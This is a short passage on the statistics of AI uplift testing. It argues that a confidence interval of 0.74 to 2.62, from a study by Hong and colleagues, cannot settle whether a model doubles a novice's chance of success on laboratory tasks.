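The burden of proof should be clear before testing starts. Failing to detect dangerous help in a small test is weak evidence of safety. If the threshold were a doubling of a novice's chance of success on a typical laboratory task, the estimate from Hong and colleagues would not show whether it had been crossed, because their interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes values on both sides of two. The whole interval would have to fall below two to rule that the threshold had not been crossed, or above two to rule that it had.
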